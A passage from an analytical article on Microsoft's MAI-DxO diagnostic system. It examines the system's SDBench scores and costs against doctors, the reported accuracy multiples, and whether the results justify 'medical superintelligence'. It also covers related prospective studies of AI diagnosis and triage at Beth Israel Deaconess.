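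The 2025 study didn't allow searching because the NEJM cases are online, and a doctor might have found the answer by looking up the symptoms. Some search engines also show AI summaries. The later study allowed searches, so doctors could have found the published cases or read AI summaries. Either would have raised their score, and if it happened, the study understates MAI-DxO's lead over doctors using books and ordinary web pages.

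### The scores

MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83.2 percent of the NEJM cases, compared with 36.1 percent for doctors with references and 22.3 percent for doctors without them. On the emergency department cases, it scored 80.3 percent and the doctors scored 46.8 percent. The table gives the NEJM results that also have an average cost per case.

| NEJM cases | Correct | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO | 83.2% | $5,430 |
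| MAI-DxO with a budget | 80.9% | $2,241 |
| GPT-5 alone | 78.9% | $8,409 |
| Doctors with references | 36.1% | $4,725 |

Using books and searches raised the doctors' score by 13.8 percentage points, an increase of more than half. They still scored 47 points below MAI-DxO, so these references closed less than a quarter of the gap. Much of the difficulty presumably lies in thinking of the right disease to look up.

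The emergency department result is in some ways more impressive, because these patients are more like those generalists see. The doctors did better on them than on the NEJM cases, but MAI-DxO did slightly worse, which is odd for more ordinary illnesses. Its score fell by only three points, and with about 300 cases in each set, chance alone can move a score by four points in either direction. The hospital records may also have lowered the score. They are messier than a journal's polished case reports, and the diagnosis in a discharge summary may be incomplete or wrong, in which case a better answer would be marked wrong.

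### Where "four times" and "1.7 times" come from

News reports have described MAI-DxO as from 1.7 to more than four times as accurate as doctors. Each figure is the system's score divided by the doctors' score, but the cases and doctors differ, and sometimes the version of the system does too.

| Claim | Where it appears | Cases and doctors | Division |
|---|---|---|---|
| "More than four times" | King and Nori | NEJM, doctors without references, 2025 | 85.5 ÷ 19.9 = 4.3 |
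| "Four times" | Nori and colleagues | The same, with a cheaper version of MAI-DxO | 79.9 ÷ 19.9 = 4.0 |
| 3.7 times | 박 | NEJM, doctors without references, 2026 | 83.2 ÷ 22.3 = 3.7 |
| "More than twice" | Reuters | NEJM, doctors with references, 2026 | 83.2 ÷ 36.1 = 2.3 |
| 1.7 times | 박 | Emergency department cases, 2026 | 80.3 ÷ 46.8 = 1.7 |

The ratio of MAI-DxO's score to the doctors' score fell from more than four to 2.3, almost entirely because the doctors were allowed to look things up. MAI-DxO's own score hardly changed, and dividing its 2025 score of 85.5 percent by the 36.1 percent that doctors scored with references gives 2.4. The "four times" figure compares MAI-DxO with doctors who had to work from memory.

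Multiples also shrink as the doctors improve. The doctors got 46.8 percent of the emergency department cases right, so even a perfect system could have been only 2.1 times as accurate. The gap in percentage points avoids this problem. It was 61 points against doctors without references, 47 against doctors with them, and 34 on the emergency department cases. 박's article is also easy to misread, because its subheading applies "3.7 times" to emergencies as well as rare diseases, while the body gives the correct 1.7 for emergencies.

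### What a diagnosis cost

The version of MAI-DxO that scored 83.2 percent spent about $5,430 per case, 15 percent more than the $4,725 that doctors with references spent. With a budget, the system spent $2,241 per case, less than half as much as those doctors, and was still right 80.9 percent of the time. The top accuracy and the large saving come from different settings of the system, so it is misleading to cite them together.

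Reports have muddled the cost comparison. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), from a Chinese technology news site, says that MAI-DxO costs half or even a third as much as doctors, while 박 gives the same fractions but compares MAI-DxO with existing systems. Each account has some basis in the NEJM figures, where the budget version cost 47 percent as much as doctors with references and 27 percent as much as GPT-5 alone. Neither account fits the highest-scoring version, which cost more than the doctors and about two-thirds as much as GPT-5 alone.

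A hospital would probably want the budget version for most patients. The full version diagnosed about seven more of the 304 cases correctly but spent $3,189 more per case, or roughly $138,000 for each additional correct diagnosis. That might be worth paying for a patient nobody has been able to diagnose, but it would be hard to justify routinely.

Per correct diagnosis, however, even the expensive full version of MAI-DxO cost less than doctors with references, at least on cases this difficult. The cost was about $6,500 with MAI-DxO and about $13,100 with the doctors.

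### What the panel adds to the model

On the 304 NEJM cases, the panel raised GPT-5's score from 78.9 to 83.2 percent, or 13 more correct diagnoses, and cut the cost per case by 35 percent. IT之家 reports that the study's data show much of the system's diagnostic ability comes from improvements in the underlying models, with the orchestrator adding to it. GPT-5 alone was more than twice as accurate as doctors with references, so most of the headline result does not depend on the panel.

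The 2025 results point the same way. Nori and colleagues tested fifteen models without the panel. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, solved 49.3 percent of the NEJM cases at an average cost of $2,745. The better model o3, from the following year, solved 78.6 percent at $7,850, a gain of 29 points. Adding a panel without a budget to o3 raised the score to 81.9 percent, a gain so small that it could have been chance, but it also cut the average cost to $4,735, a drop too large to be explained by chance.

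The panel raised accuracy by an average of 11 points across models from several companies, and weaker models benefited more. Nori and colleagues suggest that keeping an explicit list of conditions and choosing tests systematically make up for what weaker models fail to do unprompted. This seems right, and it implies that the panel will add less accuracy as models improve. The cost savings have held up better so far. Strong models working alone tend to order a lot of tests, and GPT-5's average bill was even higher than o3's.

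Some of those savings may come from telling the model to economise. In the 2025 comparison, a model working alone had instructions to ask enough questions and order enough tests to reach a diagnosis, with no mention of money, while the panel had a role devoted to costs. A fairer test of the five roles would also include a single model told to avoid waste, which might well achieve part of the savings with no extra effort.

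Microsoft designed MAI-DxO's panel mainly around GPT-4.1, but the system also got strong results with GPT-5.5, a much later OpenAI model, so the design evidently still works after several changes of model. Newer models don't always do much better on SDBench, though. Working alone, GPT-5 solved only about one more NEJM case than o3 had in the 2025 study. The remaining cases may be very hard, or some may be impossible to solve from the information the gatekeeper will release.

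### What changed after the 2025 preprint

The preprint's 21 physicians practised in the United States or Britain. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists, and half the group had at least twelve years of experience. They could take as long as they liked and order any number of tests. They averaged 11.8 minutes and $2,963 per case, and 19.9 percent of their diagnoses were correct. The best physician reached 41 percent, below GPT-4o's score.

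MAI-DxO's scores in that study covered all 304 cases, but the doctors saw only the 56 most recent, and each completed 36 on average. This difference didn't favour the AI, since the AI systems tended to do better on those 56 than on the full set. The researchers had also kept the 56 hidden from the developers until the design was final.

The 56 hidden cases also helped check whether MAI-DxO was recalling answers rather than working them out, since a language model may have seen some NEJM cases during training. Most of the 56 appeared after the training data of the 2025 models ended, and MAI-DxO did about as well on them as on the older cases, so memory can't explain much of its success. This check becomes weaker with each new model, because more of the 304 cases will be old enough to be in the training data. The test would need a steady supply of new cases to stay useful.

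Microsoft's top score fell from 85.5 percent in the preprint to 83.2 percent in *Science*, but the two figures appear to come from different setups, so the drop doesn't show that the system got worse. The higher score came from an ensemble, in which several panels work up the same patient independently and a further panel picks the best of their diagnoses. The ensemble cost $7,184 per case because the total includes every test that any panel ordered. The 2026 score appears to come from a single panel, and the closest match in the preprint is the 81.9 percent that one panel achieved with o3 and no budget. With a budget, the system scored 79.9 percent for $2,396 in 2025 and 80.9 percent for $2,241 in 2026. MAI-DxO therefore improved only slightly on the NEJM cases in sixteen months.

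The comparison with doctors has changed more, because some of the doctors now have references and the cases include more ordinary illnesses. None of the preprint's patients were healthy or had only a harmless complaint, so the researchers couldn't tell how often the system would diagnose a disease that wasn't there. The doctors' average bill also rose, from $2,963 without references in 2025 to $4,725 with them in the new study. They may have ordered more tests because their reading gave them more diseases to check for.

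Other researchers can now repeat the work. Microsoft has published the benchmark's code and five invented cases that anyone can use. The emergency department cases are open to researchers who complete training and sign a data agreement, while the NEJM cases require a licence from the journal.

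## Whether the results support the word "superintelligence"

MAI-DxO's 83 percent is a score on a simulation, while medical superintelligence would be an ability in medicine. Getting from one to the other takes an argument, which Microsoft has never set out step by step. A reasonable reconstruction has four premises:

1. The simulation measures diagnostic skill.
2. The doctors who took the test are a fair measure of human ability.
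3. Diagnosis is central enough to medicine for a lead in it to earn the label.
4. The lead will survive contact with real patients.

The premise about the simulation holds up better than expected. The premise about the doctors holds only if the claim is little more than that the AI beats generalists. The other two premises are largely untested.

### Does the simulation measure diagnostic skill?

King told Reuters that exam questions come with a tidy summary and patients don't. SDBench cases also open with a summary, though a much shorter one. The preprint by Nori and colleagues includes a long transcript of MAI-DxO working on the case of a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness and swelling. The opening lines mention thickened soft tissue around her heart and blood vessels and at the back of her abdomen, so someone had already decided to scan her and noticed the thickening.

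The panel receives more expert work later in the same transcript. When it queries the gatekeeper about earlier imaging, the gatekeeper returns a written description of an MRI, including the abnormal tissue around both kidneys and the aorta. When it orders a biopsy, it gets back a paragraph on the cells and how they reacted to each stain. In a hospital, a radiologist and a pathologist would have produced those descriptions. MAI-DxO selects what to request and works out what the results mean together. That is a large part of diagnosis, and arguably the hardest part in cases like these, but diagnosis also includes interpreting the scans and tissue samples.

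Nori and colleagues leave images for future work and think that adding them could raise accuracy. Adding them could also lower accuracy, since a scan is harder to use than a radiologist's description of it. The doctors in the study read the same descriptions, so the format gave MAI-DxO no extra information, but it did deprive the doctors of things they are used to having, such as the sight of the patient.

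The invented test results are a more serious worry. In the transcript, Microsoft labelled each of the gatekeeper's answers as real or synthetic. Twelve of the first twenty are synthetic, including most of the evidence that mattered. The panel at first favoured IgG4-related disease, an immune disorder. After an invented blood test came back normal, its leading diagnosis became Erdheim-Chester disease, a very rare condition in which immune cells called histiocytes build up in the tissues. The panel then wrote down what a biopsy and leg X-rays would show if that diagnosis was right, and the gatekeeper invented results that matched on nearly every point.

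The gatekeeper had also given an earlier hint. When the panel asked for the patient's medicines, the gatekeeper made up a list that included desmopressin, which treats a hormonal disorder that causes thirst and heavy urination. That disorder is a known complication of Erdheim-Chester disease. Two rounds later the panel asked about the drug, and the gatekeeper invented another answer confirming the disorder. The real record did mention thirst and heavy urination, so a good doctor might have reached the same conclusion without the hint, but the gatekeeper had access to the final diagnosis when it wrote the list.

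Microsoft replies that the invented results are meant to be realistic and that its physician reviewers found no leaked diagnoses. Both points are fair, and real tests on this patient might well have shown the same things. But invented results may be too clean, which the reviewers could not easily have caught. Real biopsies sometimes miss the diseased tissue, and real X-rays can come back "possibly abnormal". An evaluation in which every well-chosen test gives a textbook answer will reward good choices more than a hospital does. This probably raises everyone's score, especially the scores of those who choose tests well, so it may exaggerate the gap without having created it.

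The use of a language model to grade answers is only a small reason to doubt the results. Even if the model wrongly passed one in twenty of MAI-DxO's answers, correcting those errors would cut the system's 47-point lead over doctors with references by about five points. When humans checked the grading, most of the model's few errors were answers it had wrongly failed.

Large-scale memorisation would invalidate the results, because a system that recites published answers isn't diagnosing. The 63-year-old's case is useful evidence here too, because Microsoft ran it on 26 June 2025, the day the journal published it, so no model could have seen it in training. On the 56 newest cases, the panel with o3 and no budget limit scored 83.9 percent, slightly above its 81.9 percent on the full set.

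It is harder to rule out that the 2026 models recalled the published cases, because their training data is more recent. Nori and colleagues also say on the SDBench website that published results combine the hidden test cases with the validation cases, which developers could consult while building the system. Still, two facts count against recall as the main explanation. The emergency department records are available only under a data agreement and are much less likely to be in any model's training data, yet MAI-DxO scored 80 percent on them. And GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, scored lower than GPT-5 on the NEJM cases when each worked alone (72 percent against 78.9, according to Сизов). A newer model has usually had more chance to see the published cases, so if recall were the main explanation, one would expect GPT-5.5 to score higher.

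The simulation does measure the real skill of gathering written findings and reasoning from them, but it is tidier than diagnosis in practice.

### Are these doctors a fair measure of human ability?

Microsoft's own preprint contains the best objection to the comparison. In a passage headed "Explaining superhuman performance", Nori and colleagues describe a patient with an undiagnosed cancer. A primary care doctor would form initial ideas and refer the patient to an oncologist, who would run the advanced tests and reach the diagnosis. Nori and colleagues then ask whether AI should be compared with individual physicians or with hospital-like teams, and leave the question open.

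But if a family doctor would refer this patient, asking that doctor to name the final diagnosis, alone and through a chat window, tests them on work that family doctors don't do. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026), a consumer technology column, called this the "important catch" in the numbers. TechCrunch made the same point in October, and the *Science* study didn't fix the problem.

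Another problem is that SDBench cannot test whether MAI-DxO diagnoses more accurately than the strongest human-led health systems, although Microsoft's October definition of medical superintelligence requires outperforming them. The correct answer to each NEJM case is the diagnosis that the patient's doctors eventually reached with their specialists, laboratories and pathologists. The answers to the emergency department cases also come from hospital records. The human-led health system therefore scores 100 percent on both sets by definition. MAI-DxO could match that accuracy, and do so faster or more cheaply, but could not exceed it.

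The 100 percent figure deserves limited weight because the journal publishes cases that somebody solved, and the treating doctors may have needed weeks, several mistakes or surgery. Nobody knows how a team of specialists would do if it started from the same three sentences and had to work through the gatekeeper. It might do much worse than the original hospital. It would very likely do better than a lone generalist, but whether it could make up 47 points is unknown.

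The conditions of the 2025 study probably held the doctors back somewhat. Microsoft asked them to complete as many cases as they could during the study period, which didn't encourage long thought, and they averaged under twelve minutes per case. They never learned whether their diagnoses were right, so they had no chance to get better at an unfamiliar format. They also made requests one at a time, while MAI-DxO could send up to five questions or three tests together. But when the researchers limited MAI-DxO to one request at a time, its accuracy on the 56 newest cases didn't change, and its average cost fell from $5,084 to $3,991.

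The ban on outside help drew the most criticism. David Sontag, a computer scientist at MIT and co-founder of the medical AI company Layer Health, was impressed by the 2025 work but told *Wired* that the results called for caution because the doctors had gone without tools they would normally use. In the *Science* study, doctors with textbooks and the internet still scored 47 points below MAI-DxO, so the ban does not explain the whole gap.

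The results still lack a comparison with doctors who use AI, which was an ordinary way to practise by late 2026. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) object to the contest itself in *AI vs doctors*, a *BMJ* opinion piece, and argue that developers should aim to make good doctors better, not replace them. That is a sensible view about what hospitals should buy, but it doesn't help decide whether the word "superintelligence" is justified. The word is comparative, so anyone who uses it has to say whom the AI outperformed, and the comparison that would matter most is with a doctor who has a good model to consult.

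Nori and colleagues have a better defence when they point to doctors in remote and poorly resourced places, where no specialist is available and the realistic alternative to MAI-DxO is a generalist working alone. The study's comparison is the right one for those places, but it supports a claim about usefulness rather than superintelligence, because a system can be far better than what a rural clinic has now without being better than human medicine at its best.

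### Is a lead in diagnosis enough?

The case for giving diagnosis so much weight is that a patient with the wrong diagnosis will probably get the wrong treatment, however kind and well organised the care is. SDBench's scoring reflects this, since an answer counts as correct only if it would lead to largely the same treatment as the true diagnosis.

Most care happens after diagnosis. A person with diabetes is diagnosed once but lives with the disease for decades, during which the doctor has to adjust doses, notice side effects, and persuade the patient to take a drug that makes them feel worse. MAI-DxO stops when it commits to a diagnosis. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they treated the gatekeeper as an "oracle" about the patient and measured only accuracy and cost, leaving qualities such as empathy to other studies.

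The best evidence that AI can do more of a doctor's job is the June 2026 disease-management study by Liévin and colleagues. In it, AMIE, a Google model built on Gemini, had to revise its plans from one simulated visit to the next. Its first-visit plans were appropriate 95 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the primary care physicians.

This makes the claim about medicine as a whole more plausible than Microsoft's results alone do. If a general-purpose model can both diagnose diseases and plan treatment, Microsoft could presumably build a system that does both, though it has not yet published one. The AMIE study also repeats the weakness of Microsoft's comparison, since the humans were again primary care physicians at a keyboard. Its patients were actors following a script, whereas a real patient who stops taking the tablets may not mention it at the next visit.

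An April 2026 study of diagnosis in *JAMA Network Open* points the other way. Arya Rao of Harvard Medical School and colleagues tested a range of current language models on successive stages of clinical reasoning. The models were highly accurate at the final diagnosis but did worse at producing a differential diagnosis, according to HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026). They tended to settle on one answer while several were still possible, and Rao and colleagues concluded that they weren't ready to make clinical decisions on their own, according to M3 Global Research.

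The main measure in that study, called PrIME-LLM, is built to expose this sort of unevenness. It covers five domains of reasoning, including differential diagnosis and the choice of tests. Plot a model's accuracy in each domain as a distance along one of five spokes, join the points, and the score is the area of the resulting shape as a share of the largest possible area. With evenly spaced spokes, that share is the average of the products of neighbouring accuracies:

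score = (a₁a₂ + a₂a₃ + a₃a₄ + a₄a₅ + a₅a₁) ÷ 5

One weak domain lowers the score more than it lowers a plain average. A hypothetical model that gets 90 percent in all five domains scores 0.81. If it gets only 20 percent in differential diagnosis and 90 percent in the other four, its plain average is still 76 percent, but two of the five products fall from 0.81 to 0.18 and the score drops to 0.56.

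SDBench can hide a failure to consider other diagnoses, because it scores only the final one. Suppose two systems correctly diagnose a patient's chest pain as a strained muscle, but only the first considered a torn aorta and ruled it out. SDBench would mark both correct, though the second system will sooner or later miss a patient who is dying. The five roles in MAI-DxO partly address this, since Dr. Hypothesis has to keep three conditions under consideration and Dr. Challenger looks for reasons to doubt the leading one. Whether the roles solve the problem is unknown, because Rao and colleagues tested models, not Microsoft's panel. It would be easy enough to score the panel's lists of possible diagnoses as well as its final answers.

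Other evidence suggests that the weakness is fading. In the same month, *Science* published a different study, in which an OpenAI model did better than doctors on several reasoning tasks, including a set of emergency department cases. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) reports that the technology has come a long way since earlier models, which struggled to handle uncertainty and list possible diagnoses. Raj Manrai of Harvard, who worked on the study, said that the model had outperformed a very large group of physicians. David Reich, chief clinical officer of the Mount Sinai Health System in New York, who was not involved, called the paper "a beautiful summary of just how much things have improved" and the technology "quite accurate".

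Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, was more reserved. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, he called the paper excellent but the press release "too optimistic". The release referred to emergency room decisions, but the model only offered a second opinion on what the patient might have. It did not have to make decisions in real time or manage a patient, and neither did MAI-DxO. Two good studies from the same month had different results on how well language models draw up a differential diagnosis, probably because they used different models and scoring methods. Both tested a narrower task than the headlines implied.

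If the other premises held, diagnosis would be important enough to justify a term like "diagnostic superintelligence". Diagnosis alone doesn't justify "medical superintelligence", as Microsoft's October definition implies by covering every stage of care.

### Would the lead survive real patients?

In SDBench the patient gives detailed, accurate answers. Asked by the panel for every medicine she took, with doses and starting dates, the 63-year-old woman listed six, five of them with exact doses in milligrams. Asked about her breathing, she said that she slept on three pillows. Real patients forget doses, leave out herbal remedies, or mention something important only as they are leaving. Some lie, and others are confused or unconscious.

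The case of the man who drank hand sanitiser, which MAI-DxO solved by asking him, shows the effect on Bayesian reasoning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the panel gives this explanation a probability of 30 percent before asking. If everyone who has drunk sanitiser admits it, a "no" rules the explanation out. If half of them deny it, then out of 100 such patients, 15 would be drinkers who deny it and 70 would be non-drinkers telling the truth, so after a "no" the probability is still 15 in 85, or about 18 percent. The panel would then have to keep considering the explanation and order the blood test anyway. This makes a cheap question much less useful, and some of the savings that Microsoft reports depend on cheap questions.

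A system that assumes honest answers would drop the right diagnosis at this point. A language model could allow for denial and keep the diagnosis, but Microsoft can't tell from SDBench whether its system does.

In real care, tests also have drawbacks besides their price. To confirm its suspicion in the 63-year-old, the panel ordered a needle biopsy of the tissue next to her kidney, which Dr. Stewardship approved as essential, and it may well have been. SDBench includes the list price of such a test but not the pain, the bleeding or a two-week wait for the result. Nori and colleagues list these omissions, along with whether the hospital can do the test and whether the insurer will pay. A doctor who ordered fewer tests for these reasons would look less accurate in the simulation but might be giving better care.

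MAI-DxO's lead might survive in ordinary practice for two reasons. Missing and unreliable information hurts doctors as well, so both scores could fall while the gap stayed much the same. The hospital records are also messier than the journal's cases, yet MAI-DxO scored only three points lower on them. But the doctors scored almost eleven points higher on the hospital records, and the gap shrank from 47 points to 34. If moving one step closer to ordinary practice cut the lead by more than a quarter, moving to a waiting room could cut it further. Outside the chat window, doctors could also examine patients and consider their social context, both of which the Flinders researchers thought AI couldn't yet handle on its own.

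How often the system raises false alarms is also unknown. It was tested almost entirely on sick people, so it may diagnose disease in healthy people too. Microsoft needs to test it with real patients to find out.

### The panel or the model?

If the results do show a step toward superintelligence, it could be due to either Microsoft's panel or the underlying model. Microsoft trained nothing for MAI-DxO, although *Microsoft claims its AI tool can diagnose complex medical cases* (Mikhail, 2025) describes it as trained on the medical licensing exam. All the medical knowledge is in the underlying model, so one can test that model without the panel, as the *Science* study did. The comparisons below come from Сизов, apart from MAI-DxO's scores with GPT-5, and most are rounded.

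| Model and cases | Alone | With the panel | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, NEJM | 46.4% | nearly 69% | about 22 points |
| GPT-5.5, NEJM | 72% | nearly 87% | about 15 points |
| GPT-5, NEJM | 78.9% | 83.2% | 4 points |
| GPT-5, emergency department | about 80% | 80.3% | almost none |
| GPT-5.5, emergency department | about 85% | about 85% | none |

On the emergency department cases, the panel barely changed accuracy or cost, so MAI-DxO's 34-point lead over the doctors came from GPT-5. These are the more ordinary patients, so the finding matters to anyone considering using the system in a hospital.

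On the NEJM cases, GPT-5 alone accounts for about nine-tenths of the lead over doctors with references. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small, cheap model, beats those doctors by ten points without the panel. Even with the panel, it scores ten points below GPT-5 alone. These results suggest that model strength matters more than the panel. The panel made a larger difference for GPT-5.5, which gained 15 points from it, nearly a third of its lead, and reached the highest score of all. Without the panel, GPT-5.5 would have scored below its predecessor.

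Microsoft's researchers told TechCrunch that gains in accuracy naturally shrink as models approach the theoretical maximum. The NEJM figures fit this, since the panel helped most where the model alone did worst, but they don't fit the simpler explanation that newer models need less help. The plain instructions given to the models working alone may explain the pattern. Nori and colleagues suggested in 2025 that a model given a short prompt follows tendencies from its general-purpose training, and that the panel overrides them. Perhaps GPT-5.5 had a tendency to answer early that hurt its accuracy here. If so, a better single prompt might recover many of those 15 points, but nobody has reported trying one.

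A Microsoft spokesperson added that the orchestrator addresses the wider problem of getting accuracy and cost right together. Harsha Nori similarly told Reuters that the researchers also measure how judiciously the system works up a case. That description is fair for GPT-5 on the NEJM cases, where the orchestrator cut costs by about $3,000. It is less persuasive for GPT-5.5, whose costs fell only slightly, and it doesn't apply to the emergency department cases.

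On balance, the result is mainly evidence about general-purpose language models, with a useful but rather unpredictable contribution from Microsoft. If anything, this strengthens the claim that AI is getting very good at diagnosis, because the ability doesn't depend on one company's setup. But it weakens the suggestion that Microsoft is on a path of its own.

It also means that the published scores are already dated. Much stronger models than GPT-5 are now available, including OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and they would probably do better on harder and messier cases. This isn't certain, because GPT-5.5 was also stronger than GPT-5 but scored lower on its own. Doctors can consult the new models as easily as Microsoft can.

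### Which reading the results reach

The *Science* study establishes the weakest of the four readings of "medical superintelligence", doing better than an average generalist at one task. The margin is too large for any plausible fault in the grading or the invented results to remove. The 2025 study supports a slightly stronger claim, because MAI-DxO beat all 21 doctors and scored more than twice as high as the best of them. It is fair to say that the system is better at written diagnostic puzzles than any generalist likely to be on duty.

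If "superintelligence" means outperforming the best specialists, the results don't support the word, because no specialist took the test. Any guess about how specialists would have compared, including mine, is worth little, but the breadth of these models makes it quite believable that they would beat individual specialists in some fields. Microsoft could find out in a few months by paying some specialists to take the test. No SDBench score, however high, could show that the models outperform teams of specialists or make patients healthier, as other readings of the word require.

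The study found a strong and fairly general skill at diagnosing illness from written answers. "Superhuman" is a defensible word for that skill if the comparison is with a generalist working alone.

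## The planned study at Beth Israel Deaconess

Microsoft's planned study in Boston would have patients interact with MAI-DxO and compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. The study could show how the system handles a patient who forgets a medicine or changes the story partway through, which SDBench can't. In October 2026, Microsoft gave no start date, according to EconoTimes.

### What Microsoft has left open

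One aim of the study is to test triage in the emergency department. 字母榜 explains that MAI-DxO's follow-up questions might reveal a sign of serious illness while the patient is still waiting. Triage may be the first part of the broader study that King described, but it is a different task from diagnosis. A triage nurse does the job well by getting a patient to a doctor at once, even if the nurse can't tell whether the patient has a kidney stone or a leaking aorta.

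By early December 2026 there was no news of the study having started, and the coverage of the plan leaves some basic questions unanswered:

- Who leads the study, and who pays for it?
- How many patients will take part, and which ones will the researchers exclude?
- Which language model will MAI-DxO run on, and will it stay the same throughout?
- Will the system see test results, or can it only ask questions?
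- What will the doctors in the comparison know about each patient?
- What is the main outcome, and who decides which assessment was right?
- Who watches the conversations, and what happens if one of them points to an emergency?

The coverage doesn't mention an entry in a trial registry either, though Microsoft or the hospital may have filed one or may do so before recruiting. Researchers who register a study publicly commit to a main outcome before they see any data. Without that commitment, a team could measure twenty outcomes and present the best result as the main one.

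Whether MAI-DxO has access to test results could greatly affect its score. In SDBench, it could order a scan or a biopsy and read the result immediately. Most people in a waiting room haven't had any tests yet, so it would have to rely on its own questions and perhaps a nurse's measurements. Its 80 percent score on the simulated emergency cases is therefore a poor predictor of how it would do in a waiting room.

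### OpenAI's o1 and the hospital's emergency records

Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess have already compared an AI with physicians on the hospital's emergency patients, but only using the patients' charts. Their study, which *Science* published on 30 April 2026, tested o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o1 that works through a problem at length before answering. One of the six experiments used 76 randomly chosen emergency department charts, according to Hoodline (2026).

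The researchers compared diagnoses at three points in each patient's visit: triage, the first evaluation by a doctor, and admission to the hospital or intensive care. At triage, o1-preview gave the exact diagnosis or something very close to it for about 67 percent of patients, while two physicians did so for about 55 and 50 percent. The evaluators didn't know which answers came from the model.

That is roughly 51 patients for the model and 42 and 38 for the doctors. The model led the better doctor by about nine patients, and the gap shrank as more of the chart became available. A nine-patient lead and two doctors are limited evidence, but an advantage that was greatest when there was least to read is encouraging for a triage study. In Harvard Magazine's *AI Outperforms Doctors in Emergency Room Tasks, New Harvard Study Shows*, Adam Rodman, a senior author who directs an AI program at the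 hospital, named emergency triage as one of two especially promising uses.

The model had an easier task than MAI-DxO would have in a waiting room, because someone had already questioned the patient and written down the answers. It also worked only from text, and Medical Brief notes that the researchers didn't test how well AI reads a patient's distress or appearance. The study's preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), which Microsoft's Horvitz co-wrote, called the need for prospective trials urgent.

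Triage also involves deciding who goes first, which is a different task from diagnosis. *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) describes a more direct test of that decision by researchers at UT Southwestern Medical Center. Using emergency records from Beth Israel Deaconess and Stanford Medicine, they paired patients who had looked equally sick on arrival, only one of whom later got worse. They asked AI models which of the two to prioritise, then altered a single detail in the record to see whether the answer changed. Across 221,556 tests, one stigmatising detail led the models to give some of the high-risk patients lower priority. If MAI-DxO reads patients' records as well as talking to them, the Boston researchers should check for the same fault.

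### Google's AMIE with patients in Boston

Google has already tested its conversational system, AMIE, with patients at the same hospital. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes how AMIE interviewed patients of Healthcare Associates, the hospital's primary care practice, between April and November 2025. *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026) is Google's announcement of the study's publication in *The Lancet*.

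All the patients had booked urgent appointments. Each chatted with AMIE by text on a computer up to five days beforehand, while a doctor watched on a shared screen. AMIE asked about the problem and then suggested possible diagnoses to discuss at the appointment. The clinic's doctor received a transcript and summary of the chat.

The supervising doctors had orders to stop a chat if they saw a danger of harm or serious distress, or if the patient asked to end it. They never had to, but they spoke to the patient three times, once because AMIE had said that a past operation was still to come. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), however, reports that doctors corrected or added to as many as six chats in the published study.

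Of the 114 patients who began, 100 finished the chat and 98 also went to their appointment. Two of the others dropped out because the concerns they wanted to discuss differed from the complaints on their charts and involved pregnancy and mental health, which the study excluded. SDBench could hardly have reproduced this situation.

AMIE's first suggestion matched the final diagnosis in 55 of the 98 patients, or 56 percent. That diagnosis was among its first three suggestions in 73 patients and in its full list of up to seven in 88. Physicians who rated the lists and treatment plans found no significant difference between AMIE and the clinic's doctors in diagnosis or safety, but they rated the doctors' plans as more practical and better value. The raters weren't supposed to know whether AMIE or a doctor had produced what they were rating, but about 70 percent of their guesses were right, so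 the blinding only partly worked.

AMIE had done better in simulations, where it beat primary care doctors who could only type. In the clinic, the doctors could examine patients, read their records and see AMIE's transcript. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that this favoured the doctors. But doctors normally work this way, so the result suggests that an AI's lead in a typed simulation may shrink or disappear in the clinic. MAI-DxO could likewise lose some of its lead on emergency cases, but how much is hard to guess because AMIE is a different system and ran on Gemini 2.5 models that are now old.

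Google's study could not test whether AMIE recognizes patients who need emergency care, because clinic staff had already judged that none of the patients needed it, and none turned out to. Microsoft would be testing a harder and more dangerous task.

The study also had no comparison group, so nobody can tell how the appointments would have gone without AMIE. Doctors found the transcript helpful in 33 of the 44 visits for which they had read it and returned a survey, and they told interviewers that patients arrived better prepared. That makes the claim of better relationships in Google's headline plausible but unproven.

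### What the Boston design can show

As described, Microsoft's prospective study would assess every patient twice, once by MAI-DxO and once by a physician working independently. This makes it a paired comparison rather than a randomised trial. It can show how accurate the system is with live patients and how often it agrees with doctors. If someone watches the conversations, it can also show whether the system says anything dangerous or misses a request for help.

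Cases where MAI-DxO and the doctors disagree would be especially useful. Patients whom only MAI-DxO diagnoses correctly might benefit from a doctor consulting it, while patients whom only the doctors diagnose correctly could be harmed if a doctor deferred to it. An AI with the same overall accuracy as the doctors could still be valuable if it made different mistakes.

The design can't show that the system improves care. To keep the evaluations independent, the researchers would have to withhold the system's opinion from the doctors, at least until they had given their own. If the doctors never see it, they will treat patients as they would have anyway, and its advice can't affect the patients' outcomes. King believes the study will be the largest of its type, but adding patients would make the results more precise without changing what the study measures.

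A randomised trial would test the effect of giving doctors the tool. Researchers might randomly select the shifts in which emergency staff see MAI-DxO's assessment, then compare missed emergencies, waiting times and deaths between shifts with and without it. The result would depend on the doctors as well as the AI, since doctors may make poor use of a good tool, as they did of GPT-4 in the 2024 experiment by Goh and colleagues.

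*Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Cheng, 2026) summarises an evaluation by Taylor and colleagues of a tool that gave nurses AI advice during triage. With the tool, nurses were better at identifying patients who needed critical care, and patients moved through the department faster. Microsoft's comparison of MAI-DxO with doctors wouldn't measure such improvements in the department's work.

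Running the paired study first is reasonable, because a hospital would struggle to justify giving doctors an AI's advice in an emergency before anyone had checked that advice against real patients. But withholding the advice creates a problem if the system flags a possible stroke in someone whom the staff have told to wait. The researchers couldn't stay silent, so they need a rule, written in advance, for when to alert the doctors and how to count those patients afterwards. Dropping those patients from the analysis would discard the cases in which MAI-DxO had been most useful.

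### Who decides what was wrong with the patient?

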